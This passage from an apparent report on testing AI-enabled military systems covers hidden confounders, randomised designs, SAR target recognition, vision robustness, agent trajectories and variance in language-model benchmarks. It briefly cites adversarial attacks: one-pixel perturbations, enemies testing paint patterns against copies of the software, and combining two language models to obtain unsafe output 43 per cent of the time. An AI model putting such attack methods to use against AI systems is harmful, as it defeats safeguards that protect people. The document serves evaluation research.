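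Planners can explain more of the variation by moving features from u to z, for example by making camouflage a factor. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes that testers keep subdividing the conditions until the system is equally likely to fail on every sample within each one. He calls this the uniformity hypothesis, and admits that testers with realistic resources can hardly subdivide this way systematically. Each yes/no feature doubles the number of conditions, so twenty features produce more than a million. Wiesbrock still recommends dividing as finely as testers can manage, because he considers any approximation of the population better than none.

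Planners can also subdivide only by features they think of. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on the Air Force's testing, says that the difficult part of preparing a training set is covering all potential inputs with data, and that finding the gaps can be very hard. A test planner has the same problem, because a network's output may depend on a texture or an edge that has no name, and an expert who recognises trucks by other signs has no particular reason to suspect it.

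### When the remainder is not noise

Suppose that the planners of a test did leave camouflage off their list. The developers trained the model on many vehicles with one familiar pattern and few or none with another. On the test range, 90 per cent of the vehicles have the familiar pattern, because those are the vehicles the range owns. In the field, only half of them do. The success rates in wooded terrain are as follows:

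| Condition | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern | Range average (90/10) | Field average (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, wooded | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.933 | 0.785 |
| Night, wooded | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 | 0.675 |
| Change at night | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.038 | −0.110 |

For "night, wooded", the testers will measure a success rate of about 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, but the true rate in the field is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675. The gap of 0.22 is the difference in the share of familiar vehicles (0.4) times the difference in the model's success rate between the two patterns (0.55). It would be zero if either difference were zero.

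This calculation does not depend on the number of runs. With 100 runs in the condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.895 extends from about 0.835 to 0.955, and with 10,000 runs it narrows to between 0.889 and 0.901. The extra runs only make the testers more confident in a figure that does not apply to the field.

Differences between conditions also change from the range to the field. Night lowers the success rate by 3.8 percentage points on the range and by 11 in the field, because the unfamiliar pattern is especially hard to identify in the dark and more vehicles in the field have it. A listed factor has the same effect in both places only if it does not interact with the unlisted features whose mix has changed.

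If half of the runs on this range take place by day and half at night, light accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance in the scores. Light's share would be small in any case, because the scores are pass or fail and most runs succeed. The difference between the patterns accounts for about 25 per cent, all of which is counted as within-condition variation. An analyst who looks only at the listed factors would see a model that works well by day and slightly less well at night, with some failures that appear random.

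The testers would notice the problem quickly if they had recorded each vehicle's camouflage pattern. In 100 night runs they could expect about six failures among the ten vehicles with the unfamiliar pattern, and only four or five among the other 90. They could then weight the results for the two patterns by their shares in the field. Wiesbrock gives a similar example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester whose pictures are nine-tenths cats measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one whose pictures are nine-tenths dogs measures 86 per cent. With the actual mix in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. But anyone testing that classifier knows to count cats and dogs, whereas with camouflage someone first has to suspect that the pattern matters. And if the range has no vehicles with the unfamiliar pattern, the testers have no result for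 it to weight.

### Randomising over a wide pool

Agricultural researchers dealt with a version of this problem in the 1930s. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, imagined one experimenter testing fertilisers on a single variety of a crop while another looked for the best variety. If the second found that a different variety was better, the first would have no proof that the fertiliser results applied to it. Yates proposed including a representative selection of varieties in the fertiliser trial. If they all respond in much the same way, any other variety is unlikely to respond very differently. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, likewise wrote that a conclusion has a wider inductive basis if other conditions varied during the experiment than if the researchers kept them constant.

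For a learned system, the advice is to draw u from a wide pool of vehicles, patterns, sites and weather, and to assign these to the runs at random. Without random assignment, the familiar pattern might appear in half of the day runs but in 90 per cent of the night runs. The testers would then measure 0.785 by day and 0.895 at night, and conclude that darkness helps the model, although it makes both patterns harder to identify. Random assignment gives day and night the same mix on average. It also gives analysts a sound basis for treating the deviations from their fitted model as independent. *A fresh look at the basic principles*, a later review of the statistical rules for such trials, describes this as the essential function of random assignment.

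The size of the pool can matter far more than the number of runs. If testers draw k patterns at random from those in the field and make r runs with each, the variance of their estimated success rate is

τ²/k + σ²/(kr),

where τ² is the variance between patterns and σ² the average variance between runs with the same pattern. More runs per pattern reduce only σ²/(kr). Suppose that the field contains a great many patterns, and that at night the model succeeds 95 per cent of the time with half of them and 40 per cent with the rest. Ten thousand runs with four patterns then give a standard error of 0.14, while 120 runs with 30 patterns give 0.06. Psychologists have the same problem when they show a fixed set of pictures or words to many people. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* demonstrates that in such studies adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, which depends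 on the sample of stimuli and may be low.

Yates's inference from the sample to all other varieties also requires a large sample. If the model handles ten patterns that the testers drew at random, it could still fail on up to 26 per cent of the patterns in the field, at 95 per cent confidence. If it handles 30, that limit falls to just under 10 per cent.

The results also apply only to the pool the testers drew from. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) defines external validity as the probability that two independent repetitions of a study, of the same size, give similar results. Each repetition draws its own conditions from a distribution the experimenter must choose, and the claim to generality covers only that distribution. Two large tests on the range in which 90 per cent of the vehicles were familiar would give almost identical results,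 but both would overstate the night-time success rate in the field by 22 percentage points.

The right distribution is hard to choose for a weapon because the opponent, unlike wheat in a fertiliser trial, can change it. An enemy who discovers which pattern the model fails to recognise can paint it on every vehicle, and the success rate in the woods at night will then be 0.40, whatever pool the testers used.

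## Do a few operational factors explain when vision models fail?

Military researchers have studied this question longest in radar. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes an aircraft collects along its flight path into an image of the ground, by day or night and in any weather. Recognition software then labels each object in the image as a tank, a truck or neither. In the 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the Air Force's research laboratory funded a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) to improve such software. Researchers still use the images it released as a standard test.

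### What the Air Force varied

MSTAR's researchers called their factors operating conditions. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross sorted the conditions in the public data into target, sensing and environment. Target conditions include a vehicle's type, version and serial number, any attached fuel barrels or armour, and the position of its turret and hatches. Sensing conditions are added noise and the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. The only environmental condition for the vehicles is the collection, meaning whether the image was taken near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 or at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996.

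Researchers also divided the conditions by how far they depart from the training data. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) explains that under standard operating conditions, the test images show the same individual vehicles in the same configurations as the training images, but from different angles. Researchers usually train the software on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15. Extended operating conditions involve large changes in angle, different versions of a vehicle, or moved parts. For example, *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) counts tests at 30 and 45 degrees as extended. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) also included vehicles partly blocked from view.

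Neural networks have scored about 99 per cent under standard conditions for years, and some extended conditions seemed only slightly harder. In *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016) reported 99.1 per cent on the ten standard vehicle types and 96.1 per cent on four types at a depression angle of 30 degrees. From these figures alone, a planner would conclude that depression angle has a small effect.

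The engineers knew they had covered few of the possible combinations. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, Dudgeon (1998) listed hatches, doors, toolboxes, fuel drums, canvas roofs, camouflage and nearby buildings among the things that change a vehicle's radar image, and called measuring every combination of them "an onerous task indeed". Ten yes/no features give 1,024 states. Imaging each state from 72 directions, five degrees apart, would take 73,728 images of one vehicle at one depression angle on one patch of ground. Dudgeon considered the variation in backgrounds even larger. *Performance prediction of quantized SAR ATR algorithms* also calls full sampling of such conditions intractable.

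The public data contain 17,096 images of 23 individual objects, and tables published by Wise and colleagues show that the images cover the conditions unevenly. Only one tank has reactive armour (explosive blocks that blunt an incoming warhead), and it is also the only tank of its version, so the effects of armour and version are confounded. The 743 images with moved parts, such as a turned turret or an open hatch, show three vehicles. None of these images was taken at the shallow angles of 15 to 17 degrees that the programme used for most of its images, so the data cannot show whether an open hatch matters at a shallow angle.

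*MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes the MSTAR programme's three years of independent evaluations. Ross later sponsored Higdon's thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (2001), which found that evaluators in the field changed one factor at a time and so missed interactions. Higdon recommended factorial or fractional designs and logistic regression, which fits a model to pass/fail results. The thesis demonstrated these methods on simulated detection results, with factors such as camouflage and revetments (protective earth walls). Because the results were simulated, they show what a better design could find, but not whether real recognition software has such interactions.

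### The ground around the vehicle

In 2003 Wise and colleagues released a set of ten test missions made from the MSTAR images. They assumed that "the Collection is not a significant operating condition" and did not divide the data by it. This was reasonable because every scene is flat grassland, but grass differs in height, density and water content. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that all three affect the radar echo. The images of one vehicle type also often share a single background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), so a network could identify many vehicles by the ground they were parked on.

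Other researchers had warned of this by 2005. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured the effect with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground, then trained and tested the network on that frame. The network still classified the vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

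Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Its creators had criticised MSTAR for its single grass field. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly. For each column, he trained a separate network on images with the same part blanked out.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Surroundings removed | Guessing |
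|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard conditions | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard conditions | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, two training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

Varying the scene alone would not have revealed the problem. The standard ATRNet-STAR test covers several scenes, and accuracy is above 90 per cent, but the training images come from the same scenes. Accuracy falls by 74 percentage points in scenes the network has not seen.

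The background accounts for only part of this fall. Removing it raises accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so it was causing some of the errors. But accuracy still drops from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent for a network that was never shown the surroundings. Some of the remaining drop may also come from the ground next to the vehicle, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle only 45, which leaves about two-thirds of the square outside the box. The training data were also narrow, with 78 per cent of the images coming from one sandstone site.

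Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which its developers had trained from the start on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network's 99.1 per cent accuracy on MSTAR, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no difference between the two. With the vehicle removed from the images, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the other network 73.3, which suggests that training on radar images did not make it rely more on the vehicle.

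### What depression angle predicts

Shaya also ran something close to a designed experiment on depression angle. ATRNet-STAR has images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. He trained networks on each of the 14 possible selections of one, two or three angles and tested them at every angle left out. Each network received 230 images per vehicle type however many angles it covered, so that differences in the results could not come from the amount of data. For networks trained at a single angle, the percentages correct were as follows, with the diagonal showing held-back images from the training angle:

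| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 82.8 |

Accuracy depends mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Across all 28 pairs of training selection and test angle, this gap explains about half of the variance in average accuracy. The same gap lowers accuracy more at some test angles than at others. At a 15-degree gap, accuracy averages 39 per cent for tests at 60 degrees and 62 per cent for tests at the other angles. Together, the gap and this difference between test angles explain about 84 per cent of the variance.

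So two simple quantities can predict average performance well, but one of them describes the training data, not the operational environment. At a depression angle of 45 degrees, the network is right 71 per cent of the time if its developers trained it at 30 degrees and 41 per cent if they trained it at 15. A test planner therefore needs to know which angles the developers used, but Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that the Department may have no access to a company's training data.

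The training data can also create interactions between factors. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised the 30 types 69 per cent of the time and the other ten only 9 per cent. Accuracy had been 22 per cent when no type had training images at 60 degrees, so adding those images for the 30 types made the networks worse at the other ten. The networks misclassified nine out of ten images of these ten types as one of the 30 types they had been trained on at that angle. A tester who averaged over all 40 types would report about 54 per cent.

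### Photographs with controlled factors

Outside defence, researchers have run similar experiments on photographs, mostly with models from before 2025. They usually start from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures from the web that tend to show objects in typical places and positions. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects at home with randomly chosen rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. They collected 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113 kinds, the models of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

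That figure combines the effects of the three controlled factors and of every other difference between the two collections. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) recovered part of the loss by cropping the pictures so that the models received only the object. Framing and neighbouring objects, which were not controlled factors, had therefore contributed to the loss.

The loss also depends heavily on the model. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP, which they had trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, with an older network trained on ImageNet. Both were right on 76.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3 per cent and the older network 32.6 per cent. The rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds were the same for both, so an effect measured on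 one model gives little guidance about another, even if their scores on familiar pictures agree. Operational test results from before a model is retrained may therefore not apply afterwards.

Computer graphics allow researchers to vary one factor while keeping the rest of the scene the same. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 familiar objects in random positions and rotations. A widely used network, Inception-v3, misclassified 97 per cent of the poses, although it recognised the same objects in their usual positions. Another ImageNet network also misclassified 99.4 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. Pose clearly matters, but most of these poses, such as an upside-down fire engine, are rare in life. Later models vary in how well they handle unusual poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans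 and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that most of the networks and vision-language models they tried still failed often on such pictures, while Google's Gemini 1.5 did very well.

Rendering also makes full factorials practical. In *PUG*, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) produced one with 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. Its 215,040 pictures are enough to estimate every interaction among the five factors. For testing ImageNet models, however, they made a set with 122 pictures of each of 724 objects. That set changes one factor at a time, so it cannot be used to estimate interactions.

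Even a scene with adjustable factors has details that few planners would list. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used *3DB*, a software framework for such experiments, to render a mug containing different mixtures of water, coffee and milk. The label an ImageNet network gave the mug depended on the mixture.

For *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people annotate all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with 16 factors, such as pose, background, lighting and occlusion, by noting how each picture differed from typical examples of its class. For each of 2,200 models, they then compared the error rate on pictures with a given factor to the model's overall error rate. The models had similar weaknesses, and texture, occlusion and unusual subtypes of a class were associated with the most errors. However, the factors were not independent. Randomly changing the colours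 of training pictures made models less sensitive to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose. The annotations also describe only existing pictures, so a factor may appear harmful because it tends to occur with something else.

### Groups hidden inside a label

One of the 16 factors in ImageNet-X is the unusual subtype. Under any label, a model can do badly on a subtype without its overall score showing it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The network scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, and 0.77 for patients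 without one. An automatic warning would be most useful for these untreated patients.

A planner could have varied the patient's age, the hospital and the X-ray machine without finding this. The researchers found it because a radiologist looked through the pictures and knew what a drain meant. To find the camouflage pattern in the earlier example, someone would likewise have to inspect the failures and recognise what they share.

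Seif and colleagues give a simple example of such an inspection, using a detector that finds people and vehicles in drone video. They plotted the positions of its missed and incorrect detections in the frame and found that most were near the edges. Analysts can record position for every detection without extra effort, although a commander would not name it as an operational factor. The plot does not show the cause, which could be the lens or that objects at the edge are often cut off. Seif and colleagues offered the plot as an illustration and did not estimate how much of the error position explained.

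Software can also search for failing groups. It typically converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists, and looks for clusters in which the model is often wrong. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested one such method on 1,235 cases in which the failing group was known in advance. The method found the group in 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In a real test nobody would know how many groups the search had missed. The method also needs many failures, and an operational test with 100 runs and a 90 per cent success rate produces about ten.

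### Changes too small to list

A vision model's output can change even when every factor in any reasonable test plan stays the same. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2019) moved objects within a picture by a single pixel, which changed some networks' answers in up to about 30 per cent of cases. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) searched for a single pixel whose colour they could change to produce a wrong answer, and found one in 16 per cent of the ImageNet pictures they tried.

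A similar effect arises physically in radar, where surfaces within the same pixel reflect waves that reinforce or cancel each other, covering the image with bright and dark spots called speckle. Dudgeon explained that turning the beam by a few degrees hardly changes a vehicle's outline but rearranges the speckle. Two passes described identically in a test report can therefore give the network noticeably different images.

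In a designed test, shifts and speckle that vary by chance from run to run average out. Su and colleagues searched for single pixels that caused errors, so the pixels they found are not a random sample. A success rate averaged over ordinary runs does not indicate how often such a search would find an error. An enemy could not easily alter one pixel inside a weapon's camera, but could try many patterns of paint or netting against a copy of the software.

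### Averages and single images

Radar researchers build performance models, which predict the probability of a correct identification from operating conditions. These are the same kind of function as the m(z) that a designed test estimates. Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *ATR performance modeling concepts*, wrote that although researchers had developed many such models, there was rarely one that fitted a particular need. *Classifier models for SAR ATR performance prediction* (2024) tried several standard statistical methods for building them, using synthetic radar images to provide data that field trials could not.

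Shaya's results on depression angle allow a rough estimate of how much even a perfect model of this kind could explain. Suppose that each of his 28 pairs of training selection and test angle contributes the same number of images, each scored 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores then average 0.51, so their variance is 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.25. The 28 averages have a variance of 0.021, about 8 per cent of the total. The other 92 per cent is variation within conditions, from the vehicle type, its orientation, the scene and whatever else differed between images taken at the same angle.

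The 8 per cent is still valuable, because it separates conditions with accuracy near 70 per cent from others near 25. A designed test that included depression angle would find differences that large with few runs, and could also support a rule for use in the field, such as the one Shaya proposes. An aircraft's viewing angle is always known, so the software could compare it with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle type and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. No instrument measures how far the ground differs from the ground in the training images, and in Shaya's experiments a change of scene reduced accuracy as much as the largest gap in angle for which he had data.

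## Can models that make decisions be tested with the same designs?

In the vision tests described so far, a network's answer to one image did not affect the next one. But when a learned policy (the trained rule that turns observations into actions) steers a drone left, the next camera image shows what is on the left. Testers can still assign conditions to runs at random and compare average outcomes, but the conditions they set determine much less of the model's input.

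### How runs with the same settings diverge

Let sₜ be the state of the whole scenario at step t, including the drone's position, its battery charge and what the enemy knows. The policy π receives an observation oₜ of that state and chooses an action aₜ, which leads to a new state:

aₜ = π(oₜ), sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ).

The term wₜ covers chance events and the reactions of other people. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The planner's settings fix the starting state and a few lasting conditions, such as darkness.

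Suppose a drone has to find a vehicle in a wooded valley. Two runs start at night, in light wind, 4 km from the target. In one run, a gust moves the drone half a metre to the left, which brings a gap in the trees into view, and the policy steers towards the gap. The route passes an enemy post, whose crew jams the data link, and the drone takes 20 minutes to find the vehicle. In the other run, the gust is weaker and the gap stays hidden, so the drone turns right and finds the vehicle in 10 minutes. After the first turn, the two runs have almost no inputs in common.

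Suppose half of all runs take a route that averages 10 minutes and half take one that averages 20, with a standard deviation of one minute on each route. The overall average is 15 minutes, which almost no run takes, and the overall standard deviation is √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 minutes. Detecting a one-minute difference between two conditions, with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, would require 16 runs per condition if every drone took the same route, but about 408 with two routes.

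Analysts should record the route but not treat it as another factor, because the policy chose it. If darkness makes the drone take the slow route more often, comparing day and night only among runs on the same route would hide that effect.

Long trajectories can also create interactions. Suppose a mission fails at the first serious error, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of one in the open and a 2 per cent chance in woods. A 10-step mission then succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the open and 82 per cent in woods. A 50-step mission succeeds 61 per cent of the time in the open and 36 per cent in woods. A factorial test would show a strong interaction between terrain and mission length, although woods add the same risk to every step.

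The policy also affects the mix of unlisted features that a test covers. A vision model receives whatever camouflage and branches the range supplies, but a drone's policy partly determines which of them the drone encounters, because it controls where the drone flies. Under a retrained policy, the drone may fly elsewhere and encounter different features. Replaying recordings from the old policy's flights would show how the new policy responds to those images, but not where the drone would have flown under the new policy.

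### What counts as a repeat

The unit of replication is a complete run from a fresh start. Twenty missions of 600 decisions each give 20 independent results, because decisions within a mission share its route, weather and opponent. If the scores of any two decisions in a mission have a correlation of 0.1, the 12,000 decisions estimate the average score about as precisely as 12,000 / (1 + 599 × 0.1) ≈ 197 independent decisions would. Light stays the same throughout a mission, so missions are like the trips in a split-plot design, and testers have only 20 missions from which to estimate the effect of light.

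A fresh start means resetting everything the system carries over between runs. If an agent keeps notes from one mission to the next, the runs depend on each other, and the independent unit becomes a whole series of missions that starts with an empty memory. Random run order allows for learning by human opponents, but a test against three crews still has a sample size of three for opponents.

In a simulator, running the same policy from the same starting state with the same random seed (the number that determines all the simulated chance events) normally produces the same trajectory. Repeating the run adds no new information, so testers have to vary the seed.

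Training also introduces randomness. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that in deep reinforcement learning, this randomness made reported improvements hard to interpret, and comparisons based on a few runs per task proved unreliable. If the services will field one trained copy of a policy, testers should repeat missions with that copy. But if the claim is about the training method or future retrained versions, the sample size is the number of trained copies, which is one even if that copy flies ten thousand missions.

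### Teams of autonomous agents

Laura Freeman, the co-author of *Taking the Next Step*, later worked on this problem at Virginia Tech. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a paper she co-wrote, distinguish local factors, which belong to one agent, from global ones, such as the number of agents, their positions, the links between them and the weather. Their example is a network of satellites that searches for suspicious shipping and tracks what it finds. They propose a different design for each level of the system:

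- Testers first run the central controller, which assigns tasks to the satellites, in simulation. They insert unusual vessels into historical traffic and vary each vessel's country, type, size and location. Combinatorial interaction testing ensures that every combination of a few factor levels appears at least once, and an adaptive method adds runs where performance is uncertain or changes sharply.
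- They then test a satellite with real hardware and simulated sensor inputs, using a designed experiment. One factor is how well the software handled the scenario in the earlier simulations.
- Once the network is in orbit, each ground team handles several scenarios, so that analysts can compare scenarios within teams. The number of qualified operators limits the size of this test.

Tests at higher levels are therefore fewer and more realistic. The plan saves runs only if results at the lower levels predict mission success, which Lanus and colleagues list as an open question. They also point out that ordinary designs waste runs when agents are identical, because swapping two of them changes nothing. Six identical satellites, for example, can occupy six positions in 720 equivalent ways. These arrangements are no longer all equivalent once one satellite is damaged or has learned something the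 others have not.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that testing components separately can be misleading. In one experiment, an attacker who combined two language models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The paper also reports that for seven of ten recent schemes for coordinating agents, the claimed effect was smaller than the variation between runs.

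### Experiments on language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. A language-model agent combines a model with software that lets the model call tools, such as a database search, and read the results before it continues, so an agent's run is also a trajectory.

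Experimenters can vary the task, the wording and layout of the prompt, the order of its parts, the seed and temperature, and the tools. Most of these are easy to change, so they can run experiments thousands of times larger than any field trial.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompts of standard tests without changing the correct answers. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

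| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Taking the worst change of each kind exaggerates the typical drop. But the pattern differs greatly between models, as it did with photographs. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. Changes also interacted. Some pairs lowered the accuracy of one small model by up to about 45 per cent, and the result depended on which change came first. An ordinary factorial design that records only whether each change is present has no term for their order.

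Layout also matters for models that read pictures. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that labelling the answer options with capital letters instead of lowercase ones raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, and using numbers raised it by 5. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which rearranging the answer options moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself, according to work that Richard and colleagues cite.

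An agent's results can vary between runs even when the test conditions stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The score from one pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Trajectories often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and went on to use different solution strategies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 and 0.10 in two attempts at the same expense claim. Variation was greatest on complex tasks involving several applications, where an early difference can affect more of the later decisions.

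*Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a power analysis of the programming data, which found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the benchmark and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. The standard formula for comparing two systems gives the same numbers if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, since 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 2² ≈ 9 for a 2-point improvement. But this calculation applies only to those 500 tasks.

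If the claim is about similar tasks in general, repeating the same task soon stops helping, as do extra runs with the same camouflage pattern. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) measured intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark, so 59 to 95 per cent of the variance in scores was between tasks and the rest was between repeats of the same task. Compared with one run per task, even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only 23 per cent at the lowest correlation and 3 per cent at the highest.

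### Treating tasks and wordings as samples

A mixed-effects model handles these sources of variation together. In a simple version, the score on task i with wording v is

Y = μ + βz + αᵢ + φᵥ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + ε.

Here z is a factor whose levels the tester chose on purpose, such as whether the agent has a search tool, and β is its fixed effect. The terms α, φ and αφ are random effects: the model treats each task, each wording and each pairing of the two as a draw from a larger population, and estimates how much such draws vary. The remainder, ε, is the variation between repeats. With N tasks, V wordings of each and R repeats, the variance of the average score at one setting of z is

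σ²_task/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_pair/(NV) + σ²_repeat/(NVR).

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the four standard deviations are 0.30, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. Running fifty tasks ten times each with one wording takes 500 runs and gives a standard error of 0.070. Running the same tasks once with each of ten wordings also takes 500 runs, but gives a standard error of 0.048. With a single wording, adding tasks cannot bring the standard error below 0.05.

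Messing applied a fuller version to a safety benchmark in which language models judged the answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, and wording for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would almost halve the standard error at nine times the cost. In this application and another, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small. A military test that relies on a model to score trajectories would also need to treat the choice of judge as a source of variance.

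Messing found that wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance in scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than 25 per cent to it in commercial models and about half in most open-weight ones. Part of the discrepancy arises because they analysed single answers, while he analysed the average score, in which many individual changes cancel. They also could not separate wording from randomness between runs, so their figures are upper bounds on the effect of wording. Their wordings included typos and stray symbols, whereas he used four orderly variants. A staff officer typing in a hurry would produce wordings more like theirs, while a program that fills in a fixed template would produce wordings more like his.

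The results of a mixed-effects analysis therefore apply to the populations that the tasks and wordings represent, and to the model, temperature and tools tested. If planners choose fifty scenarios because they are easy to stage, the results apply only to scenarios that are easy to stage. Repeated runs of one model also cannot replace a sample from a population. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that variation between sessions of one model reflects randomness in its responses, not differences like those between people.

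Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction. *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST demonstrates mixed-effects models on data from 22 language models and three benchmarks. These give narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions.

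The UK AI Security Institute has published a method for small samples, which are common in military testing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) groups repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and uses results from all areas to improve the estimate for each one, even with fewer than 20 data points. This can make an unusual area look too normal. If an agent does well in most missions but fails both of its runs under jamming, its estimated success rate under jamming will lie between zero and its rate in the other missions.

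Matteucci and Neumann propose choosing the number of tasks by running a small batch, estimating how many tasks would make two repetitions of the study agree, and continuing until the study is that large. They applied their measure of agreement to 45 language models. On some kinds of task, the rankings agreed almost perfectly at any sample size, which can happen when most models fail most of the tasks and tie. Agreement between repetitions therefore does not show that a test distinguishes good systems from bad ones.

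### Agents for command and control

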